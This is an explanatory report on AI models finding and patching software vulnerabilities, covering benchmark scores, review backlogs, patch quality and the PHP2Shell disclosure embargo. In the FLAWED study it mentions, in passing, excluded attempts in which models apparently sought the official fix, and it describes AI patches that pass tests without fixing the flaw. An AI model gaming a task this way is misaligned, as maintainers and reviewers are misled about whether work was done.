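Mozilla's team told Anthropic that minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and proposed patches helped it trust the reports. A minimal test case is the smallest input that still triggers the bug. For example, cutting a long web page down to the few lines that trigger the bug saves a maintainer from having to find them.

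### CyberGym

Researchers often measure bug-finding ability with CyberGym, an academic benchmark with 1,507 tasks, according to *ExploitGym* (2026). In the standard version, a model gets the code of a program that contains a known vulnerability, along with a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

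The table lists some results from 2026. TechSpot reported the scores for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI published those for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The others come from CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026), a report on a Microsoft launch.

| Model or system | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, in Google's CodeMender tool | 83.2% |
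| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% |
| Microsoft's MDASH | 95.95% |

The four systems scoring between 83.1% and 83.8% differ by only about ten tasks, so their order means little. MDASH is clearly ahead, but it is a harness rather than a single model, and SecurityWeek describes it as coordinating more than 100 specialised AI agents across several models. In this test it combined GPT-5.4 with a smaller security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which handled up to 90% of the queries. A good harness can apparently make up for a weaker model, at least on tasks like these.

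Writing for Anthropic, Ben Asher and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5 was already close to solving all of CyberGym in late 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where Opus 4.5's successor scored only 66.6%. They may have counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, which would give a much higher figure.

CyberGym's tasks are easier than finding new bugs because every task contains a vulnerability and gives the model a rough idea of what to look for. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a model would report a bug in code that has none. Some of the bugs and their fixes may also have been in a model's training data.

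Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) built a successor, CyberGym-E2E, which covers the whole process from discovery to patch. Models score close to the maximum on this benchmark too. According to TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), Microsoft reported in November 2026 that its newer model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, succeeded on 92.3% of the tasks, compared with 91.5% for a larger rival. Microsoft excluded 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with its training data, so the difference between the two models is six or seven tasks out of 813.

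### More candidates than people can check

The benchmark scores suggest that finding bugs is no longer the main constraint, and Anthropic's experience supports this. By October 2026, its models had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software in six months, and people had reviewed about 6,000. Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces counts as a candidate before anyone sorts the results, so many may turn out to be trivial or wrong.

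The backlog has grown since then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives figures from two updates of the dashboard:

| | 26 August 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed by outside firms | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Share confirmed | 91.4% | 94.2% |

The firms reviewed about 20 candidates a day between the two updates. At that pace, reviewing the 31,590 candidates still unreviewed by November would take more than four years, even if Claude found no more.

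A 94% confirmation rate is impressive, given how often maintainers used to receive reports of bugs that didn't exist. But it probably overstates the share of remaining candidates that are real. Anthropic doesn't describe the reviewed candidates as a random sample, and it would make sense for reviewers to start with the ones that look most serious and best supported. The rate also counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers decide not to fix, so it doesn't measure how many reports led to a fix.

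The increase from 91.4% to 94.2% doesn't necessarily mean that Claude's newer findings were better. The number of confirmed findings rose by 1,433 while the number reviewed rose by only 1,368, so reviewers must have changed some earlier verdicts, or Anthropic must have changed what it counts.

Duplicates were a bigger problem than the confirmation rate suggests. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the findings it has committed to disclose. EconoTimes reports that the ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, and that Anthropic had marked 1,654 of them, more than a fifth, as duplicates. Anthropic found that many of the bugs it had already reported to maintainers were duplicates of its own findings, which lowered the total number of reports on the dashboard. Some maintainers had therefore received reports of the same bug more than once, despite the checks.

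Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free service that sends reports without human review to projects that opt in. Skipping the review lets Anthropic send reports sooner.

### Thousands of findings and 99 reports

In a pilot of MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft sent maintainers only findings that people had checked. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

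The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes a Microsoft and GitHub trial that suggests fixes to open-source maintainers. A Microsoft security model did the first scan, and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The projects included ImageMagick, an image-processing tool, and Netty, a networking library.

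The researchers spent about two days on each project, and each project produced 16 or 17 reports on average. That comes to about one person-hour of checking per report if one researcher worked on each project, or about seven if all seven did. Either way, checking tens of thousands of candidates this carefully would take a very large team.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 bugs. These fixes are better evidence that the bugs were real than the researchers' own verdicts, because maintainers know the code and have little reason to fix something that isn't broken. The other 44 may be real too, since maintainers may not have got to them yet. The companies left thousands of findings unreported, and the pilot doesn't show how many of those were real bugs.

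MDASH grew partly out of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to develop systems that could find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest, which ended in August 2025. Microsoft writes that Team Atlanta won the $29.5 million contest with a system that found and patched real bugs in complex open-source projects, and that several of its members joined the group that built MDASH. A year later, the group still needed people to check what MDASH found.

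### Larger counts with less checking

Much larger figures come from Project Glasswing, whose partners include companies that scan their own software. TNW (2026) reported that Glasswing's models found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a summary of a Reuters report, puts the total from April to July 2026 at more than 100,000.

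The summary doesn't specify whether anyone confirmed these vulnerabilities or whether the Glasswing total includes duplicates. That total is not directly comparable with the 6,009 confirmed findings on Anthropic's dashboard, which covers only open-source software. If it counts findings before review, it may be more comparable with the dashboard's 37,966 candidates.

OpenAI reports that Codex Security scanned even more code, covering more than 30 million commits (recorded changes to code) in over 30,000 codebases between its launch in March 2026 and late June. The tool first builds or reads a threat model, a description of who might attack the software and how. It then looks for plausible vulnerabilities, gathers evidence for each one and develops a patch.

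In that time, people marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and an automatic check classified over 500,000 more as fixed. The first number is stronger evidence because someone looked at each finding. The second is about 17 findings per codebase. OpenAI doesn't explain how the automatic check works or how severe the findings were. Code can change for many reasons, so a finding that disappears from a later scan may never have been a vulnerability.

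## Writing a patch and checking that it works

A correct patch removes the cause of a vulnerability, so that no input can trigger it, without changing the rest of the program's behaviour. The maintainer also has to be willing to accept the patch and look after it. Language models can now write a plausible patch for a few dollars, so most of the effort goes into checking which patches are correct.

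### A patch that blocks only one file

Suppose an image viewer written in C sets aside a 1,000-byte buffer for a picture's caption and copies the caption from the file without checking its length. A researcher reports that a file of exactly 5,000 bytes, with a 4,000-character caption, crashes the program. The table shows how four possible patches would handle that file and three others. A caption of 1,000 characters overflows the buffer by one byte because C adds an end marker.

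| Patch | Reported file | Same file with one more character in the caption | 2,000-byte file with a 1,000-character caption | Harmless 50,000-byte file with a short caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject files of exactly 5,000 bytes | Rejected | Overflow | Overflow | Opens |
| Reject files of 5,000 bytes or more | Rejected | Rejected | Overflow | Wrongly rejected |
| Reject captions over 1,000 characters | Rejected | Rejected | Overflow | Opens |
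| Reject captions over 999 characters | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Opens |

All four patches stop the reported crash, but only the 999-character limit removes the cause. The maintainer might still prefer to cut long captions short so that people can open the picture, and tests cannot determine which approach is better.

### What each check misses

Testers usually start by rerunning the original trigger, preferably with a sanitizer. This shows only that one input no longer causes an error, so the patch that rejects 5,000-byte files would pass this test.

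They then try variants of the trigger, such as shorter and longer captions, or other ways of reaching the same code. Adding a single character is enough to show that the 5,000-byte patch doesn't work. But choosing good variants requires understanding the cause of the bug. A tester who thinks large files are the problem might try only larger files, and would then approve the patch that rejects everything from 5,000 bytes up. The risk is greater when the same model writes both the patch and the variants, because one misunderstanding can affect both.

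The project's existing tests would catch that second patch if they include a large image. But they mostly check that the program does its normal job, and seldom include attacks. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) warns that generated patches can overfit the available tests, passing them without fixing the security problem.

New fuzzing around the changed code might find the one-byte overflow that the 1,000-character limit leaves behind. It could still miss a bug that appears only after a rare sequence of operations, like the one in CGIF. It also won't reveal that a harmless picture no longer opens, because the program reports an error instead of crashing. Running the old and new versions on many harmless files and comparing the results would catch that.

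Finally, a person reads the patch. A good reviewer may notice that it fixes a symptom but not the underlying flaw, or that the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the code. It is less clear how reliably reviewers do this with AI-written patches. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with eight patches for four vulnerabilities. The experimenters had already tested the AI-written patches, checked them by hand and discarded any that failed, so the experiment can show how people regard working patches but not how often they would approve a bad one.

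The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, recommends requiring both automated tests and human review. OpenSSF (2026) warns that AI frequently patches symptoms instead of causes, breaks neighbouring features or adds subtle new flaws. It also advises developers to turn every fixed vulnerability into a permanent test. For the image viewer, the 1,000-character caption would be a better permanent test than the reported file, because three of the four patches fail it.

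### The FLAWED study

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.* (August 2026), researchers at the password manager company 1Password measured how often AI-written patches for difficult vulnerabilities were correct. F.L.A.W.E.D. stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". The figures here come from 1Password's summary, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), which the company updated in October.

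The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser safeguards that verified defenders get. They chose one vulnerability each in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's Gemini command-line tool. Each fix had to involve changes in several files, functions or code paths. Keith Hoodlet, a co-author, told Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* that the vulnerabilities also had to be serious enough for defenders to want a quick fix, and less than two months old so that the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

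Each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, 20 for each combination of nine prompts and three test environments, for a total of 6,480 across all models and vulnerabilities. Some prompts contained correct information about the cause and the fix, and others contained errors. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official fix, and sorted the remaining 6,080 by outcome.

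| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else for the worse | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The last row matches the "half" in the title of Hoodlet's interview. The study itself counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to exploitation without making any erroneous change to the application. About three quarters of the patches failed this stricter test, whereas the researchers had expected more than 67% to pass.

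Some patches in the middle row rejected valid input along with malicious input. Others replaced a list of what the program accepts with a list of what it refuses, which is usually weaker because an attacker needs only one dangerous input missing from the list.

Even with carefully checked guidance, only 31% of patches met the standard, compared with 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the fix. A report of a real bug can therefore still lead to worse patches if it gets the cause or the fix wrong.

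More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile, because they blocked the route to the dangerous code instead of removing that code. In Spring AI, an attacker's text could reach a component that evaluates expressions and can run commands. Both models often wrote patches that neutralised selected characters in the text. The correct fix replaces the component with a restricted version, so it no longer matters which characters get through. Fewer than 31% of all patches closed the vulnerability without being fragile, even counting those that changed unrelated behaviour.

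An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including some validation. If both models succeeded 26% of the time, a clean fix would cost roughly $8 to $11. That estimate excludes the cost of identifying which patches are clean, work that 1Password describes as far from trivial.

These rates don't apply to vulnerabilities in general. The thousands of patches covered only six vulnerabilities, which the team deliberately chose to be hard, and success varied considerably among them. A missing length check, which may need a one-line fix, is probably much easier for a model to repair. The researchers also kept the default tool settings and cost limits, and acknowledge feedback that these may have limited the models' performance. CyberScoop points out that they did not test newer models such as Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol.

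The results are still hard to reconcile with the scores above 90% on CyberGym-E2E, which also tests patching. Newer models and easier bugs probably explain much of the gap, but part of it may come from how strict each test's criteria are for accepting a patch. Anthropic advised the 1Password team to check patches by running the software instead of just inspecting the code, and to keep experts as the final reviewers.

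### Systems that test their own patches

Early automatic patching was much less successful. According to Meta (2025), Google's first published attempt to repair fuzzing crashes with language models fixed 15% of them. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* describes the system that came fourth of seven finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. The system found 28 vulnerabilities and successfully patched 14.

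Google now attaches AI-written patches to some of the bug reports that OSS-Fuzz sends to maintainers. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz passes the crash details and the source code to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. CodeMender explores several possible causes in parallel before it writes a patch. The system then tests the patch in an isolated environment to check that the code compiles, the crash is gone and the functional tests still pass.

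The image viewer's patch for 5,000-byte files could pass all those tests if no ordinary test file were exactly that size. CodeMender's search for the underlying cause should make such patches less common, and Google engineers review every patch before it goes out. Google describes this review as temporary, for the test phase that began in July 2026. OSS-Fuzz keeps testing enrolled projects, so it may also find inputs that get past a weak patch after the maintainer has accepted it.

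The service covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. It also withholds patches from projects whose rules restrict AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram don't say how many patches maintainers have accepted, so CodeMender is hard to compare with the models in the FLAWED study.

OpenAI's Codex Security also verifies the patches it writes, and a person decides which to apply. Since June 2026, it has been able to write patches in bulk for a backlog of reports from other scanners. It can check the reports first, which matters because a wrong diagnosis roughly halved the success rate in the FLAWED study. OpenAI attributes hundreds of thousands of fixes to the tool, but that figure doesn't show how many patches left the software's other behaviour intact.

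Patch the Planet involves more human review. OpenAI founded it with the security company Trail of Bits, and the first participants included Python, Go and the download tool cURL. Maintainers set the priorities, and security researchers check both the bugs and the patches before passing them on to the maintainers. In the first five days, maintainers accepted dozens of patches into their code. Their acceptance is better evidence that a patch works than a passing test, although maintainers make mistakes too.

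The researchers also used OpenAI's Codex for differential testing of cryptographic libraries. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that this testing uncovered an encryption issue in one Python library and several problems in how libraries handle security certificates. The team planned to contribute the certificate cases to x509-limbo, a shared collection of tests. Library developers could then use the collection to check their fixes and to notice if a later change reintroduces a problem.

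Many of the flaws are logic errors. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* lists one in Scapy, a tool for working with network traffic, in which text from a network packet can end up in a generated document and cause files on the user's computer to be read. To test a fix, someone first has to decide which files the document should be able to read. The list links many issues to pull requests, which are proposed code changes, but a pull request doesn't show that the maintainer has accepted the patch.

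### Proving that a program won't crash

Testing checks a program only on the inputs tried. In 2016, OSS-Fuzz was running four trillion tests a week. At that rate, trying every possible ten-byte input to a single program would take almost six billion years. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range.

The image viewer shows how this works. Let $n$ be the number of characters in the caption. Copying it writes $n+1$ bytes, so the program is safe if it copies only when

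$$n + 1 \le 1000$$

With the 999-character limit, the program copies the caption only if $n \le 999$, so the condition holds for every caption. If the limit is 1,000, $n$ could be 1,000, so the proof fails at the point where the bug is, even if no tester has tried a caption of that length. A real proof also has to cover every loop and memory access in the program, which makes it extremely long.

A proof checker, a comparatively small program, verifies each step of a proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an excellent job for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. People used to do most of the proof writing. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

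In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries that OSS-Fuzz tests. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. Nobody could read that much, so confidence in the proofs depends on the checker. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. It sometimes had to patch a library before it could complete the proof.

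The project turned existing fuzz tests into proofs. Each test reaches its library through a small program called an entry point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the guarantee. For each entry point $P$ and every input $x$,

$$\text{size}(x) < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; P(x)\ \text{exits normally}$$

Exiting normally means finishing without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). For these inputs, the proof gives a guarantee that no amount of fuzzing could. A patch that blocked only one bad file would fail, because the other bad files would still break the guarantee.

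The guarantee doesn't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the 239 entry points never reach. An application might also call the same functions in an order the test program doesn't use. The test programs are single-threaded, so the proofs don't rule out errors that arise when several threads run at once.

The proofs also don't show that a library works as intended. An image library that rejected every picture would still exit normally, and so would an online shop that showed customers each other's orders. Developers still need functional tests and a reviewer to catch a patch that breaks something else. Whenever the code changes, someone has to redo the affected parts of the proof.

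Claude proved these properties for the compiled programs instead of the source code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, explains that this removes the need to trust the compiler, which may have bugs. But people still have to trust the mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux that the proof relies on. The programs were compiled for a RISC-V processor, while most personal computers and servers use other designs. The same source code compiles to different instructions on those machines, so the proofs don't directly cover the versions most people run.

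Proving that software is correct requires a precise statement of what it should do. "Does not crash" means much the same for every library, which helped Anthropic and Theorem cover 123 of them. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves much more about a single library, which implements encryption for the messaging app Signal. The proofs cover properties such as authentication and the secrecy of earlier messages if an attacker later steals a key. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and an agent guided by people wrote the specification. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties to prove. If those lines describe the wrong property, the checker will still accept a valid proof of it.

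## Reporting bugs and releasing fixes before attackers use them

A correct patch protects users only after they install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw is. Security researchers therefore usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainers privately and publish details of the flaw only when a fix is ready or a deadline passes.

In the image viewer example, the researcher would send the maintainer the file that crashes the program and set a deadline, commonly 90 days. The maintainer would write and test a patch, and might share it early with the companies that package the viewer for Linux users. Under an embargo, everyone who knows about the flaw would agree to keep it secret until a set date. On that date, the maintainer would release the fixed version with a public notice, which usually includes a number from the CVE catalogue that identifies the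 flaw.

The deadline puts pressure on vendors that might otherwise leave a flaw open for years. It is also a bet that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. If outsiders have a chance $p$ of finding it on any given day, the chance that somebody has found it after $t$ days is

$$1-(1-p)^t$$

With an invented daily chance of 0.1%, the risk over 90 days is about 9%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the risk rises to about 60%. A 30-day deadline would lower that to 26% but give the maintainer only a third of the time to write the fix.

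### Deadlines in company policies and EU law

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published rules for handling flaws they find in other people's software. Google's rules come from Project Zero, its team of vulnerability researchers, and also cover the Big Sleep agent.

| Company | Default deadline for a fix | Wait before publishing technical details |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90 days | Usually about 45 days after the fix |
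| Google | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw | 30 days after the fix, if the vendor meets the deadline |
| OpenAI | None | No fixed period |

OpenAI's June 2025 policy leaves the timing of disclosure open because the company expects models to find more complex bugs, which take longer to fix properly. Overworked maintainers will probably prefer this flexibility. Users may be worse off, because a slow vendor has less reason to hurry and users don't know they are exposed.

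Since July 2025, Google has also announced which product has a flaw within about a week of reporting it, without technical details. This gives companies that build on the product time to prepare, but it also shows attackers where to look, which helps them more if they have a model that can search for the flaw.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets much shorter deadlines for a different duty, telling the authorities about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw in their product is being exploited, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The law counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it on a system without the owner's permission, so a failed attempt doesn't count.

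From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will also have to report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. Maintainers will probably receive more reports, but more of them should come with patches.

### What a patch gives away

Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program. If the new version added a maximum length to the hostname function, a reader would know at once that the old version had been unsafe. Volker Dusch is an AI security engineer at the PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language. He told Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before, including for compiled programs, which are harder to compare because nobody can read them directly.

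Google's and Anthropic's policies delay the public explanation of a flaw by an extra 30 or 45 days, but the patch is already public during that time. The delay therefore gives less protection against an attacker whose model can work out the flaw from the patch.

Users may have to wait for several projects to release patches in turn. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, summarises a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. According to the paper, each component of an application may need its own patch and release, in sequence. If a GIF library's patch has to pass through an image tool and a web framework before it reaches an online shop, and each step takes a week, the shop stays exposed for three weeks after the library's patch becomes public.

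### The maintainers' inbox

Maintainers first complained about AI-written reports because so many were worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the download tool cURL, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 because so many were poor. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the problem is now the number of reports rather than their quality. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF, the industry group, dates the change to the spring of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders stronger models. He says Stenberg now sees the value of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

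Good reports also take time to handle, especially when several people send the same one. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The team behind the encryption library OpenSSL told Poireault that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine.

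Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and closed another 106 reports, about one a day, because they were duplicates, didn't reproduce or didn't describe a vulnerability (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). The team still had a backlog. Daubois writes that a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long to rule out as a real bug takes to confirm.

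Administrative steps add to the delay. Many open-source projects rely on GitHub for their CVE numbers, and Daubois reports that some of GitHub's reviews now take weeks. PHP assigns its own numbers, so it can publish as soon as a fix is ready.

Money for this work is scarce and unevenly distributed. The Linux Foundation brought in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, brought in about $2.4 million. Zorz cites six authors who note that most users of open-source software never pay for it. PHP's security team consists of volunteers and a few developers paid by the PHP Foundation, and Daubois asks for sponsorship several times in one post.

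### Attempts to lighten the load

PHP accepts reports when AI helped find the bug or write the report, but the sender must first reproduce the problem and understand it. The team wants the smallest script that triggers the bug and a clear explanation of what an attacker would gain. Reporters most often leave out detail in the explanation. These rules help only if people follow them, so the team also uses a model, which it gets through the top tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, to check proofs of concept and spot reports with a common cause, though a person still makes every decision.

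The OpenSSF guide for developers, released in October 2026, recommends looking for bugs and confirming them in separate steps, because an AI agent that does both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities. The guide also recommends repeated runs, because a single run will probably miss some bugs. Repeated runs should help a project find more of its own bugs, but they would add to the large number of incoming reports if outsiders sent in the results of every run.

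Another approach is to send a fix with the report. In the first week of Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes between April and October 2025. AI-written patches often failed in the FLAWED study, so a fix saves the maintainer time only if someone competent has checked it.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October 2026, lets maintainers opt in to receiving more bug reports. It sends them without human review, which removes the bottleneck at Anthropic but leaves the checking to the project. A project with paid security staff may gladly accept that, but the checking could overwhelm a lone volunteer, since Anthropic's reports included many duplicates even after review.

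Companies that depend on open source have also begun to organise. Poireault counts at least five coalitions and projects launched between May and July 2026, including Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, which has $5 billion in backing. Lightwell focuses on the software versions that Red Hat's business customers run, so it will probably do little for projects those customers don't use.

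The US government's Gold Eagle programme, announced in July, is meant to become a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. A shared register could cut duplicate reports if researchers checked it before reporting a bug. But it would also hold details of many unfixed flaws in one place, which would make it very attractive to spies.

### Two years without a fix for PHP

All these pressures affected the disclosure of two critical flaws in PHP in October 2026. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. They were in memory management and error handling, parts of PHP that almost every request uses.

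The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one flaw back to 2024. A developer noticed the first signs of it while fixing a problem from PHP's first external security audit in years. Someone worked out that the flaw might be exploitable in theory, but nobody found a practical way to exploit it.

The security team drew up several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, making it easier to knock servers offline, or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of people.

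The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, and on 11 August it reported a way to exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. In its *Patch the Planet* statement of 21 October, OpenAI credits Calif with using GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of two critical flaws, and Wiz with independently finding both.

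Three organisations had reported the same flaw within two weeks. A 90-day deadline from the first report would have run until 9 November, and the flaw was unlikely to stay secret that long when so many people could find it.

Fixing the flaw became the Foundation's top security priority. The same mistake could appear in many places in PHP's code, and the developers had to find every instance. They also had to prepare the release with many other organisations, because most people get PHP from a Linux distributor or a hosting company, not from the project. Dusch told Barnes that the team helped prepare fixes for versions it no longer supports, while OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts. Companies such as Cloudflare prepared firewall rules to protect sites that would be slow to update.

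Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, said close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo. If each had even a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

### The week of the release

The plan was to release the fix on 22 October. The table shows what happened instead, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | The security company Chainguard hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw itself that night |
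| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online, and PHP moves the release to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed builds |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time of PHP's release |
| 26 October | A US agency lists the flaws as exploited by attackers |

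The first leak contained no technical details. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the posts gave the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2. A forum user later said they had broken the news embargo without knowing about the restrictions, according to *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* (Tom's Hardware).

PHP then publicly announced the upcoming release, urging users to prepare and saying it might release the fix earlier if details became public or there was evidence of active exploitation (quoted in Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). The Foundation decided against an immediate release because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it.

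Calif's video did more damage. The firm deleted it, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes it sped up other people's attempts to write exploits (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

Some site owners went offline until they could update. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, and that the Something Awful forums and the explain xkcd wiki shut down temporarily. According to Greig, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. This was sensible for a hobby site, but a hospital or a tax office can't do it so easily.

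### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard supplies ready-built open-source software, so it had received the patch in advance. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gives three reasons for publishing early: Chainguard had found the bug and built an exploit with little effort, much about the bug was already public, and several security vendors had reported exploits in the wild. Lorenc says disclosure guidelines allow an early release in that case, and that Chainguard made the builds available to everyone.

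Adermann denies that anyone had confirmed a working exploit. Adermann says the vendors had seen only probing and attempted exploits, and that Chainguard acted without consulting the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the disclosure group immediately. Reports of exploits were hard to judge that week. Dusch checked several exploits shared online and found that they worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

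Amazon's finding gives Lorenc some support. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches. The attempt came three days before the CVE numbers appeared online, so if it used the real flaw, either details of the bug had leaked or an attacker had found it independently. But the attempt doesn't show that an attack succeeded, and the Foundation had not identified a working exploit when it released the fix.

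Lorenc's first reason is stronger than it may seem. Chainguard says it used a frontier model with a basic prompt asking for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It also had its own harness and knew that PHP had something to find, so its success doesn't show that anyone could have stumbled on the flaw. But by the afternoon of 20 October, attackers also knew there was something to find. They had about 23 hours until the scheduled release, which was longer than the one night Chainguard had needed.

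Even so, the early release probably did more harm than good. It protected users of Chainguard's builds six hours and 19 minutes sooner, but it gave attackers a fix to study while nearly everyone else was still waiting for one. Broadcom, which also distributes PHP, held its builds back and reports publishing them less than an hour after the official release (Broadcom, 2026).

### Where the disclosure failed

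The private reports and the repair went fairly well. The team fixed a difficult problem at the core of PHP and prepared a release across dozens of organisations in 71 days. The earlier delay was more serious, because a fix in 2024 or 2025 would have reduced or prevented the October emergency. Waiting was easier to defend when nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, but the team could have released an imperfect fix then and improved it in ordinary releases. The security team has since begun to decide by majority, and the Foundation says its leadership would now hear about a stalled fix much sooner.

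The embargo failed because there was no agreed way to end it early. PHP's notice mentioned "evidence of active exploitation", but Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about whether probing qualified. A written rule could have settled beforehand what counts as evidence, who decides, and how everyone else is told. The EU's definition of active exploitation would have supported Adermann's view. A stricter rule for critical flaws might count repeated attempts with the right technique as enough, since waiting for a successful attack means someone has already been harmed.

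Calif could have kept its video off any public account until the release, and Chainguard could have pressed the PHP team to release the fix to everyone sooner. Companies that saw attempts could have sent the evidence directly to PHP. The forum user's mistake suggests that embargo messages should state the restrictions clearly, including in any excerpt someone might forward.

OpenAI published a five-stage disclosure plan based on the case. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), the plan lets maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first. That could keep the group told early smaller, although PHP had to include many vendors because its users get the software from so many places.

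### After the patch came out

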